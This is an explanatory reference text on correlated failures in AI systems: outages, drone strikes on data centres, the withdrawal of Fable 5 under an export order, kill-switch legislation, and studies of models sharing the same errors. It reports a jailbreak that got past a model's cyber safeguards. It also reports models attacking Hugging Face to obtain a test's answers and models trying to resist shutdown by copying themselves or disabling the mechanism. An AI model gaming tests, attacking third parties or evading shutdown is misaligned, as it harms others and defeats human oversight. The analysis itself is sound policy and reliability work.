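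Tools are another obstacle. Each provider has its own format for requesting a web search or running code, and some tools run on the provider's machines. An agent that keeps its documents in OpenAI's file search cannot reach them from Claude when OpenAI is down. Even going back to the same service may not restore everything. After the September outage, OpenAI warned that some people who controlled Codex from their phones might have to pair the phones again.

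The backup model may also be worse at the job. Suppose a business has adjusted its instructions until its main model gets each step right 99 percent of the time, but the backup gets only 97 percent right with the same instructions. For a task with 20 steps, the main model succeeds about 82 percent of the time and the backup only about 54 percent. A business that tests the backup with a few single questions would hardly notice the difference. It should test whole tasks, with the real tools and permissions. Ticong recommends removing the main model from a workflow to check that employees can still finish their work.

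Waiting is better for many tasks. An agent that has spent two hours rewriting a program loses little by pausing for 34 minutes, but a customer service line cannot pause for that long. Pausing also avoids handing the agent's half-finished work to a model that nobody has tested on that task. Tauschek suggests deciding in advance, for each kind of work, whether to queue it, send it to another model or give it to people.

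Someone also has to notice the failure quickly. Duke University's IT office first told its users about Claude's problems at 8:29, more than two hours after they began, according to Duke OIT's *AI* (2026). By then most of the affected models had recovered. A program that sends each model a test request every minute would have found the fault much sooner, though it could switch providers needlessly after a brief error.

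Some customers can keep the same model during an outage by using it through another company's servers. Amazon and Google both sell access to Claude, and their customers were less exposed to the bugs of August 2025. They may have been spared again on September 3, since Anthropic's statement that day covered its own website, tools and programming interface, and neither cloud company reported an outage. A business with accounts at both Anthropic and Amazon could switch between them without rewriting its instructions or retesting its agents on a different model, although some tools could differ. Switching would help if a building or network failed, but not if the fault were in Claude itself.

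## Attacks and government orders that reach a whole fleet

Unlike an accident, an attacker can choose which part of a system to hit and when. Suppose a robotaxi operator depends on ten computers. If any of the first nine fails, 1 percent of the cars stop, but if the tenth fails, they all do. A random failure of one computer stops about 11 percent of the cars on average. An attacker who can reach any of the ten will pick the tenth and stop the whole fleet.

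An accident also does the most damage only if it happens at a bad time. The defect in Microsoft's Exchange Online gateways did no damage for more than three months, until maintenance, extra traffic from Teams and the busiest hour of the day coincided. An attacker can wait for an hour like that, or for a blackout, when a city most needs clear roads.

Past outages are a poor guide to the risk of attack. A component may have run for years without trouble only because nobody had a reason to attack it, and a growing fleet can create that reason. Suppose criminals must spend $1 million to prepare an attack on one operator and can extort $500 for each car they stop. Stopping a fleet of 1,000 cars would bring in $500,000, so the attack would lose money, but stopping 4,000 would bring in $2 million. A government at war may attack regardless of the cost.

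### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

On March 1, 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, objects hit an Amazon data centre in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire. Amazon confirmed the next day that drones had struck two of its sites there and that another drone had landed near a third site, in Bahrain, and damaged it. According to The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*, Reuters knew of no earlier case in which military action had disrupted a major American technology company's data centre. An estimate of this risk based on past outages would therefore have been close to zero.

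Drone strikes on Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain took down about 60 of the company's services in the region, 404 Media reported. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) lists businesses, financial institutions and government bodies among those that relied on them. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and in some cases water used to put out fires caused further damage. Amazon could not repair this physical damage by changing a configuration file, and it warned customers to expect a long recovery (Bloomberg Government's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026)).

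Amazon divides each region into availability zones, which are separate data centres meant to back one another up. The UAE region has three. According to Amazon's notice in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war*, two were badly impaired and the third kept running, but some of its services had trouble because they depended on the other two. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) concludes that the usual backup arrangements failed because the attacks damaged several sites at once.

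Suppose a bank spreads its work evenly over three zones and keeps each at 60 percent of its capacity. If one zone fails, the other two can take over by running at 90 percent. If two fail, the last zone receives 180 percent of what it can handle and must turn away about 44 percent of requests. Spreading the work locally still helps, since a bank with everything in one building would lose all of it if that building were damaged. But the arrangement depends on zones rarely failing together, and an attacker who wants to hurt a country's economy has a reason to hit several.

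Amazon moved some computing to other regions and urged customers in the Gulf to back up their data or move their work elsewhere. Millward (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)*, reports that drone activity disrupted Amazon's Bahrain region for a second time on March 23, so a customer who had moved there from the UAE would have had to move again. A copy in Europe would have been out of the drones' range, but keeping one costs money and slows responses, and the law may forbid some banks and government bodies to store their data abroad. A customer whose only copy was in a damaged building could not move it until Amazon restored access.

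### A manufacturer's link to every bus

In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, tested whether outsiders could interfere with its electric buses. It examined a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. Ruter found that Yutong has a digital connection to each of its buses, which it uses to update the software and diagnose faults. Someone could in theory use this connection to interfere with a bus, according to Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*. ScandAsia reports that the access extends to the battery and power systems, so the manufacturer might be able to stop or disable a bus.

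Ruter found no evidence that anyone had misused the access. The buses' cameras were not connected to the internet, so no one abroad could watch through them, which had been one of the fears behind the test. Some reports made stronger claims than Ruter did. TVP World wrote that the buses' software and power systems "could be controlled from abroad", omitting Ruter's "in theory". In *Norway stages European 'Cyberbus-Gate'*, the German trade magazine Nahverkehrs-praxis mocked the affair as a "cyberbus thriller" that had put Yutong on the defensive across Europe.

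A Yutong spokesperson said the company encrypts the data and uses it "solely for vehicle-related maintenance, optimization and improvement", according to Newsday. That may well be true, but a government could still order the company to use its access, or criminals could steal that access. Norway has about 850 Yutong buses (EVMagz), and Ruter runs about 300 Chinese-built ones.

The test is weak evidence that Chinese buses are riskier than European ones, because the two buses also differed in age. Sustainable Bus' *Ruter identifies cybersecurity risks in connected electric buses during tests* connects the risk to remote software updates, which are common in modern buses. Any manufacturer that can update a fleet remotely can reach every vehicle in it through the same link. Waymo used such a link to keep its whole fleet away from flood-prone roads within a day of the San Antonio accident.

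Cutting the link would remove the danger but also prevent quick repairs. Ruter has a less drastic option because its buses' critical systems are not closely connected to one another. Engineers can isolate the remote connection, put a firewall in each bus and inspect updates before installing them. Inspection also delays urgent security fixes, so it works best for changes that can wait. The buses have human drivers (Fortune, 2025), who could help passengers if a bus stopped. A robotaxi has no driver and depends more on its connection, so it would be harder to isolate.

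### One weakness in a shared model

Thousands of products may be built on one model, and they all inherit its weaknesses. If a *jailbreak* (a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards) works on the model, it will probably work on most of those products, except the ones that add effective checks of their own. Flaws in software libraries (ready-made code that many programs include) spread in the same way.

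Anthropic released two versions of a new model on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few partners, for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have stopped it from looking for. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that hundreds of millions of people had access to the model, so any of them who learned the technique could have tried it.

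The weakness seems to have been minor. Anthropic later found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models, including competitors' models, so others could check. It also said it knew of no jailbreak of Fable 5 that had led to harm.

Anthropic trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests, and it blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Because the model runs on servers that Anthropic can update, one repair protected every product built on it. A flaw in a software library usually takes longer to remove, because the owner of each program that uses it has to install the corrected version. But the new classifier also blocked more harmless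 requests during ordinary programming, and this affected every customer.

### The order of June 12

A government can stop a fleet without breaking into any system. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) describes a "de facto AI model licensing system" in the United States, in which companies in practice need the government's approval to release their most powerful models, although Congress has passed no law requiring it. The strongest evidence for this is what happened to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their release.

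On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon called administration officials about its researchers' findings. At least five other companies also called that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad.

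The order did not cover Americans, but they lost access too. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. Checking nationality would have kept the effects much closer to what the order required, but it would also have meant collecting identity documents from millions of people.

| Who lost access | Why | When access returned |
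|---|---|---|
| Foreign users of Fable 5 | The order covered them | July 1 |
| American users of Fable 5 | Anthropic could not tell them from foreign users | July 1 |
| American organisations that defend critical infrastructure with Mythos 5 | The same | From June 26, for those the government approved |
| Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft | The order covered the model wherever it ran | Anthropic promised it "as quickly as possible" after July 1 |

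Access through a second cloud company can protect a customer when a building or network fails, but it did not help customers during the withdrawal. The withdrawal lasted more than 18 days, over a hundred times as long as Claude's outage on September 3.

### What customers did

Anthropic's older models stayed available, and some customers were moved to them automatically. *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* reports that the software company Cosmic switched its agents to Opus 4.8, an earlier Anthropic model, and that they stayed on it after July 1 unless customers switched them back. Gartner, a research firm, advised businesses to decide which model should take over each kind of work rather than rely on Anthropic's automatic replacement. Switching to an older model from the same company is likely to require fewer changes than switching to a competitor's, but it wouldn't help if the next order covered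 all of Anthropic's models.

Digital Today reports that other companies became newly interested in models they could run on their own machines. In Europe, the withdrawal strengthened calls for local alternatives. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, told Fortune (2026) that Europeans had always known they depended on American technology but had "never really felt" it. Nine days before the order, the European Commission had proposed laws to support European cloud, AI and chip companies, but companies take years to develop a competitive model with such support.

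One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. The American company, which has employees in Canada, argued among other things that the order exceeded the government's powers. The government lifted the controls on June 30. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change on X, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

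### Was using the model an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that new regulations usually need. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It also cited a regulation against exports that might help military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

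Both powers apply only to exports. When someone in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, the model stays on its servers and only the answer crosses the border. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked the power to control it.

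Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the government could justify treating access to a model as an export by arguing that users can copy some of its abilities by training another model on its answers. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the rules do not treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The regulation on military intelligence is also an awkward basis for an order that barred every foreign national, including Canadians.

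The order has some legal basis. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, argues that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a powerful AI model is exactly what they are meant to control. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal framework plausible and suggests that the model's answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. However, the letter named the models rather than particular answers.

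### Was the order justified?

David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had shown how to turn the model into a working cyberweapon. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused. If a model does give attackers a dangerous new ability, a government that waits for a full investigation may act too late.

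Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that other companies' models could do the same things. It argued that the standard behind the order would prevent every leading company from releasing a new model. If Anthropic's later tests were right, the order protected almost nobody, because an attacker could have used GPT-5.5 instead. The government lifted the order after Anthropic added one classifier, which also suggests that the problem was narrow. But Anthropic made other promises at the same time, including earlier government access to new models, and these may have influenced the decision.

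The process was minimal for a decision that affected so many people. The letter did not explain the technical concern in detail. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Rozenshtein also points to the administration's earlier disputes with Anthropic. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the new order. These disputes do not prove that officials acted out of hostility, but the public could not find out because the letter was secret and gave few reasons.

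Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, under a law with clear standards. It objected to how the government had used that power.

### One authority over competing companies

An executive order of June 2 set up a voluntary system for reviewing new models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On June 26, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. The government cleared a wider release in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that together these steps amount to licensing, since companies have seen what can happen to one that refuses a request.

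The think tank is a regular critic of the administration, and its most serious examples are hypothetical, such as a president giving one political party early access to a new model. It also accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Its criticism of secrecy is stronger, because the rules of the voluntary system were still unpublished in October. Conner lists basic questions this leaves open, including which models the system covers.

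The system makes customers dependent on US government decisions, whichever American company they use. In June, a business could switch from Fable 5 to an OpenAI model, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models. But if officials decided that a certain level of hacking ability was too dangerous, they could restrict every American model above that level at once. China's freeze on robotaxi permits after the Wuhan shutdown similarly affected Baidu's competitors.

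### The switch as a safeguard

The power used to withdraw Fable 5 could also be used to stop a dangerous system within hours. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during a test of their hacking ability, its models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face to get the test's answers. That week two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow them down, suspend them or shut them off (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026)).

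The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the homeland security secretary order such steps after a "covered incident". Such incidents include an AI system's unintended behaviour killing at least ten people or doing $100 million in damage, and a system interfering with its own shutdown or escaping its developer's control. A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, though this would not suspend the order, and could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Disobeying could cost up to $20 million a day.

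These conditions are stricter than those the Commerce Department used. Amazon's researchers found a weakness, but nobody reported deaths, large losses or a model out of control, so the bill would probably not have allowed the June order. The bill would leave export controls in place, so officials could still use that looser power instead. It also excludes incidents during structured testing, and lawyers could argue over whether this exempts the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test but went beyond it.

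Whether a switch does more good than harm depends on how often officials misuse it and how much each use costs. Suppose it prevents harm *H* in each real emergency and costs *C* each time someone uses it wrongly. With *q* real emergencies and *w* wrongful uses over some period, the switch is worth having if

*qH* > *wC*

If *H* is $20 billion and *C* is $1 billion, the switch is worthwhile as long as there are fewer than 20 wrongful uses for each real emergency. If hospitals and banks come to depend on the model and *C* rises to $10 billion, the limit falls to two. Tested backups make outages less harmful, and they also make a switch safer to use because they lower *C*.

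The bill partly accounts for this. When writing the rules on shutdown capability, the secretary must consider the risk to critical infrastructure, as well as slowing a system down, disabling one ability, or moving work to a backup or an earlier version. In an emergency, however, the bill requires only that an order be proportionate to the incident, and does not specifically mention the hospitals and power companies that might be using the model. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises a similar concern about businesses.

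The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* objects that the administration in office would decide when to use the switch. Sharing the decision could help. Suppose three officials would each approve a mistaken shutdown one time in ten and fail to respond to a real emergency just as often. If any two of them can order a shutdown, both error rates fall to about 3 percent, provided the officials judge independently, which they would not do if all three relied on the same company's report. The bill requires the secretary to consult two other officials but does not require either to agree.

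A shutdown switch might also fail when it is needed most. Semafor points out that AI models have already tried to resist shutdown by copying themselves, hiding their motives or disabling the mechanism. Turning off a company's own servers does not stop a copy running elsewhere.

The same limit applies to models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that developers lose control of the weights once they are public. A business that ran such a model on its own machines in June 2026 could have kept working even if the model's developer had received a letter like the one Anthropic received. If the model had turned out to be dangerous, officials would have had to find everyone with a copy.

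## Do different systems fail independently?

A customer with two providers can keep working when one has an outage or has to withdraw its model. The second provider protects against the first one's mistakes only if it does not make the same ones, which is doubtful when both companies train similar models on much the same text. In a *monoculture*, so many people use one design that a flaw in it affects nearly everyone. The obvious remedy is to use several designs, which researchers tested on ordinary software in the 1980s.

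### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In *N-version programming*, several people or teams separately write programs for the same task. A computer runs all the programs and accepts the majority's answer. If each program fails on one input in 1,000 and they fail independently, any given two will fail together on one input in a million. The Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control the flaps and slats on its wings.

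Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students each write a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Nine studied at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. They worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more inputs and compared their outputs with a thoroughly tested reference program's.

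The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07 percent. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 126 times in a million. It happened 1,255 times, far too often to be chance, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Many of the shared failures came from mistakes that are easy to make. The programs sometimes had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. One program failed 231 times because of this mistake. Another failed 37 times, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs. The shared faults involved students at both universities, so a common teacher cannot explain them.

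Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and some of his former students objected that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults, that a class project was a poor test, and that the task was too small to allow much variety. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than the critics' own, judging by the failure rates the critics had published. They also pointed to a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities, which used a process close to the one the critics recommended and also found that failures were not independent. This evidence answers the complaint about discipline well. The complaint about size is harder to dismiss, since Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one small program they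 had tested.

Combining the programs still reduced failures, but by much less than it would have if they had failed independently. When Knight and Leveson combined them in groups of three, the average failure rate fell from 0.0007 to 0.00004, about a seventeenth of what it had been. With independent failures, it would have fallen to about 0.000001, which is 40 times lower still.

### Why separate work fails together

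Two programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, expressed this mathematically. Imagine everyone who might write the program, and let *t* be the share of their versions that would fail on a given input. Now pick two versions at random:

- On an input with a given *t*, each version fails with probability *t*, so both fail with probability *t*².
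- Over all inputs, the chance that both fail is the mean of *t*².
- The variance of *t* is the mean of *t*² minus the square of the mean of *t*.

Rearranging the last line gives

P(both fail) = (mean of *t*)² + variance of *t*

Independence would give only the first term. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which is rare in real tasks.

Suppose *t* is 0.1 on 1 percent of inputs and 0 on the rest. The mean of *t*, p, is 0.001, so a single version fails on one input in 1,000. The mean of *t*² is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001, so two versions fail together on one input in 10,000. If they failed independently, they would fail together on one input in a million, a hundred times less often. The correlation between the two versions, r, is the variance of *t* divided by p(1 − p), or about 0.1. The 1,000-car fleet at the start of this reference has the same p and r.

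The table shows how the rate of joint failures depends on how the risk of failure is spread across inputs, even when each version fails on one input in 1,000 overall.

| Share of inputs that cause trouble | Share of versions that fail on them | Two versions fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.2% | 50% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

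In the bottom row, a second version doesn't help, because all versions fail on the same inputs. Adding voters to a majority vote can even do harm, because it makes a wrong majority more likely on any input where more than half of all possible versions fail. In an example that Eckhardt and Lee thought realistic, five versions with a majority vote failed about a hundredth as often as one version. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed less than a hundred-thousandth as often as one version.

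The formula assumes that both versions come from the same population. If one team uses a very different method, its versions have their own *t*, and the variance in the formula becomes the covariance between the two *t*s. If the covariance is negative, the versions fail together less often than independent ones would. For example, a car that relies on cameras and one that relies on lasers might fail in different weather. Choosing a different method can therefore reduce joint failures more than hiring another team and leaving its method to chance.

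It is hard to prove that two systems are independent enough. American aviation rules effectively allow a critical system no more than one failure in a billion hours, and a billion hours of testing would take one machine about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at that level of reliability.

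### Coding agents take the same test

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to AI agents instead of students. They had 23 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each write the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests.

On a million further inputs, two or more of the 48 programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Most of the failures came from one geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, a program should find the smallest circle that contains them. Many of the agents' programs instead used the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies'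 agents. None of the accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed, so a customer who used only Codex would have done better than one who mixed providers at random.

Voting still helped. Single programs failed 387 times in a million on average, and groups of three failed 131 times. However, much of the gain came from outvoting one unusually bad program, which accounted for 10,469 failures. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. The experiment covered only faults in the code. Ron and colleagues did not test whether a mixture of agents helps when a network fails.

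*Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compares 19 coding agents on the same 500 tasks and finds some that look easy but that every agent fails. Copies of a single model are presumably even more alike than these agents. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, point to the summer 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents took part and few refused.

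### Models that choose the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. Much of their data came from two public leaderboards that record how models answer multiple-choice questions. Hugging Face's leaderboard had 349 models and about 12,000 questions, and Stanford University's Helm had 71 models and about 14,000. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

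When two models both answered a Helm question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Each question has three wrong options, so random choices among them would match a third of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the models' wrong answers matched 42 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent for random choices.

Two models from the same company agreed more often in their errors, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. A shared base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face. More accurate models also agreed more often in their errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for the company. On Helm, an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy added about 5.5 points. Customers who buy the best models from two companies may therefore get less variety than they expect.

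The 60 percent figure applies only to questions that both models get wrong. If both are wrong on 4 percent of questions, they give the same wrong answer on 2.4 percent of all questions. The baseline of one third assumes that models are equally likely to pick each wrong option. Many models pick the more plausible wrong options, as many people do, so part of the agreement above that baseline comes from the questions. Whatever their cause, shared errors mislead a customer who relies on two models to check each other.

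Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right. Let *o* be how often they agree and *e* how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. Their similarity is

(*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

The similarity measure is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always agree. Suppose two models each get 90 percent of four-option questions right. If they were independent, they would both be right 81 percent of the time and pick the same wrong answer about 0.3 percent of the time, so their expected agreement, *e*, is about 0.813. If they actually agree on 90 percent of questions, their similarity is about 0.46. The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to each option, so two models that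 only slightly prefer different answers still count as similar.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more capable the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar mistakes, so difficulty did not explain the trend, and the researchers could not establish what did. They also had nine models grade other models' answers, and the graders gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for those models' accuracy. A business that uses one company's model to check another's may therefore get too lenient a check.

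### What the 2026 studies add

Some apparent similarity comes from the multiple-choice format. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found that the largest shared pattern among 24 models, apart from general skill, was a preference for certain answer letters. The pattern depended on one small model, though, so the finding casts little doubt on comparisons of hundreds of models.

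Panels of models show the practical effect of shared errors. If *k* judges have an average correlation of *r*, they carry about as much information as

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

independent judges. The bracket is the same one that widened the spread of stopped cars in a fleet. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, which makes them worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independence would predict less than one. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

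A majority vote among many models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. If 15 models were each right 80 percent of the time and erred independently, the majority would be right more than 99 percent of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, including 14.1 percent where the majority vote failed to produce the right answer.

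*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Some of this correlation would occur among any good forecasters, since an unlikely event makes them all wrong in the same direction.

Shared failure is more common in some tasks than in others. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that all the models tested failed on the same 5.2 percent of a set of mathematics problems, but that each of 130 graduate-level science questions was answered correctly by at least one of the 52 models tested on them. Eckhardt and Lee's formula would suggest such a difference, because how *t* varies depends on the kind of problem.

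Choosing a different family of models, which usually means a different developer, may help less than expected. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examined how often two models both accept a false statement. If they accept false statements at rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation *r*, the answer is

p₁p₂ + *r*√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

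Suppose two models each accept 20 percent of false statements, and the correlation between their errors, *r*, is 0.36. Both models will then accept the same false statement 9.8 percent of the time. Replacing one with an equally accurate model from another family might lower *r* to 0.26 and the joint rate to 8.2 percent. But if the replacement accepts 25 percent of false statements, the joint rate is 9.5 percent, and most of the gain is lost.

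Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in practice when they read the judgments of 15 models from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another method of reading the models, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

Company names are only a rough guide to how differently two models work. Tieman and Markou measured the differences among 38 models by how well a compression program could exploit patterns shared by their answers. On all ten tests, models that differed more by this measure shared fewer wrong answers. Groups of five models chosen to differ in this way gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other equally capable groups. A bigger difference in design may help more. *Replicability, Reproducibility,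 and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) compares RoBERTa, an older and differently built language model, with newer ones. RoBERTa and a newer model both misclassified only about a quarter of the documents that at least one of them got wrong.

### When the better algorithm gives worse results

Monoculture can do harm even if nothing breaks. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms hiring from the same applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use an algorithm available to both. All rankings contain random errors. The firms' own errors are independent, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. One firm, chosen at random, hires first, and the other then hires the highest remaining applicant in the ranking it uses.

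Suppose there are three applicants, one strong and two equally weak. A firm's own ranking puts the strong applicant first 60 percent of the time, second 20 percent and last 20 percent. The algorithm is more accurate, putting the strong applicant first 70 percent of the time, second 15 percent and last 15 percent.

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two choices and miss the strong applicant only when it ranks that person last, so the strong applicant gets a job 85 percent of the time. If both firms make their own rankings, the firm that hires first misses the strong applicant 40 percent of the time. The second firm then compares that applicant with the remaining weak one and chooses correctly 70 percent of the time. The strong applicant gets a job 88 percent of the time, because the second firm's own ranking often corrects the first firm's mistake.

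| Choice of ranking | Chance that a firm using its own ranking hires the strong applicant | Chance that a firm using the algorithm does | Chance that either firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own | 44% | – | 88% |
| One uses the algorithm | 40.5% | 50.5% | 91% |
| Both use the algorithm | – | 42.5% | 85% |

A firm improves its own chances by adopting the algorithm, whatever its competitor does. But if both adopt it, both do worse than if neither had. The best result comes when only one firm adopts it, but the other firm then has a reason to adopt it too.

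The problem disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough. In this example, an algorithm that ranks the strong applicant first 80 percent of the time, second 10 percent of the time and last 10 percent of the time would get that person hired 90 percent of the time, even if both firms used it. The harm also depends on the firms competing for the same people. Two hospitals that diagnose different patients would both gain from a more accurate shared model, although they would make more of their mistakes together.

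Kim and colleagues tested these predictions in a simulated job market with real CVs. Among the markets run by language models, firms did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model, as expected. They did best when each used a recent model from one of five companies. Those models were more alike than a random selection, but their higher accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds no grave risk to overall welfare in its own hiring model, but leaves open how large the loss could be in Kleinberg and Raghavan's.

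In one of Kim and colleagues' hiring simulations, 20 firms each interviewed the quarter of applicants they ranked highest. If the firms had ranked people at random, only 0.3 percent of applicants would have received no interview. When the firms used up to 20 different language models to rank them, about 20 percent received none. Some of these applicants were probably unsuited to the job, but a good applicant whom one model misjudged could not count on the other 19 firms to notice the mistake.

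### Outages and mistakes

Using separate providers usually protects much better against outages than against mistakes. Suppose each of two providers is down 0.5 percent of the time and gives a wrong answer on 5 percent of tasks. If their outages are independent, both are down only 0.0025 percent of the time, a 200th of the rate for one. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, similar to the correlation among the nine judges, both are wrong on about 2.2 percent of tasks, a little less than half the rate for one. Outages can also be correlated when providers share data centres, as probably happened to Claude and Grok, but a customer can avoid that by choosing providers that use different ones.

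Customers also notice an outage, whereas a wrong answer may look just like a right one. A backup that starts only when the main model is down doesn't catch the main model's mistakes. To catch them, a business has to run both models on every task, which roughly doubles the cost, and someone has to decide which answer to accept when they differ. In this example, comparing the answers would reveal the mistakes on the roughly 5.7 percent of tasks where exactly one model is wrong, but not on tasks where both models make the same mistake.

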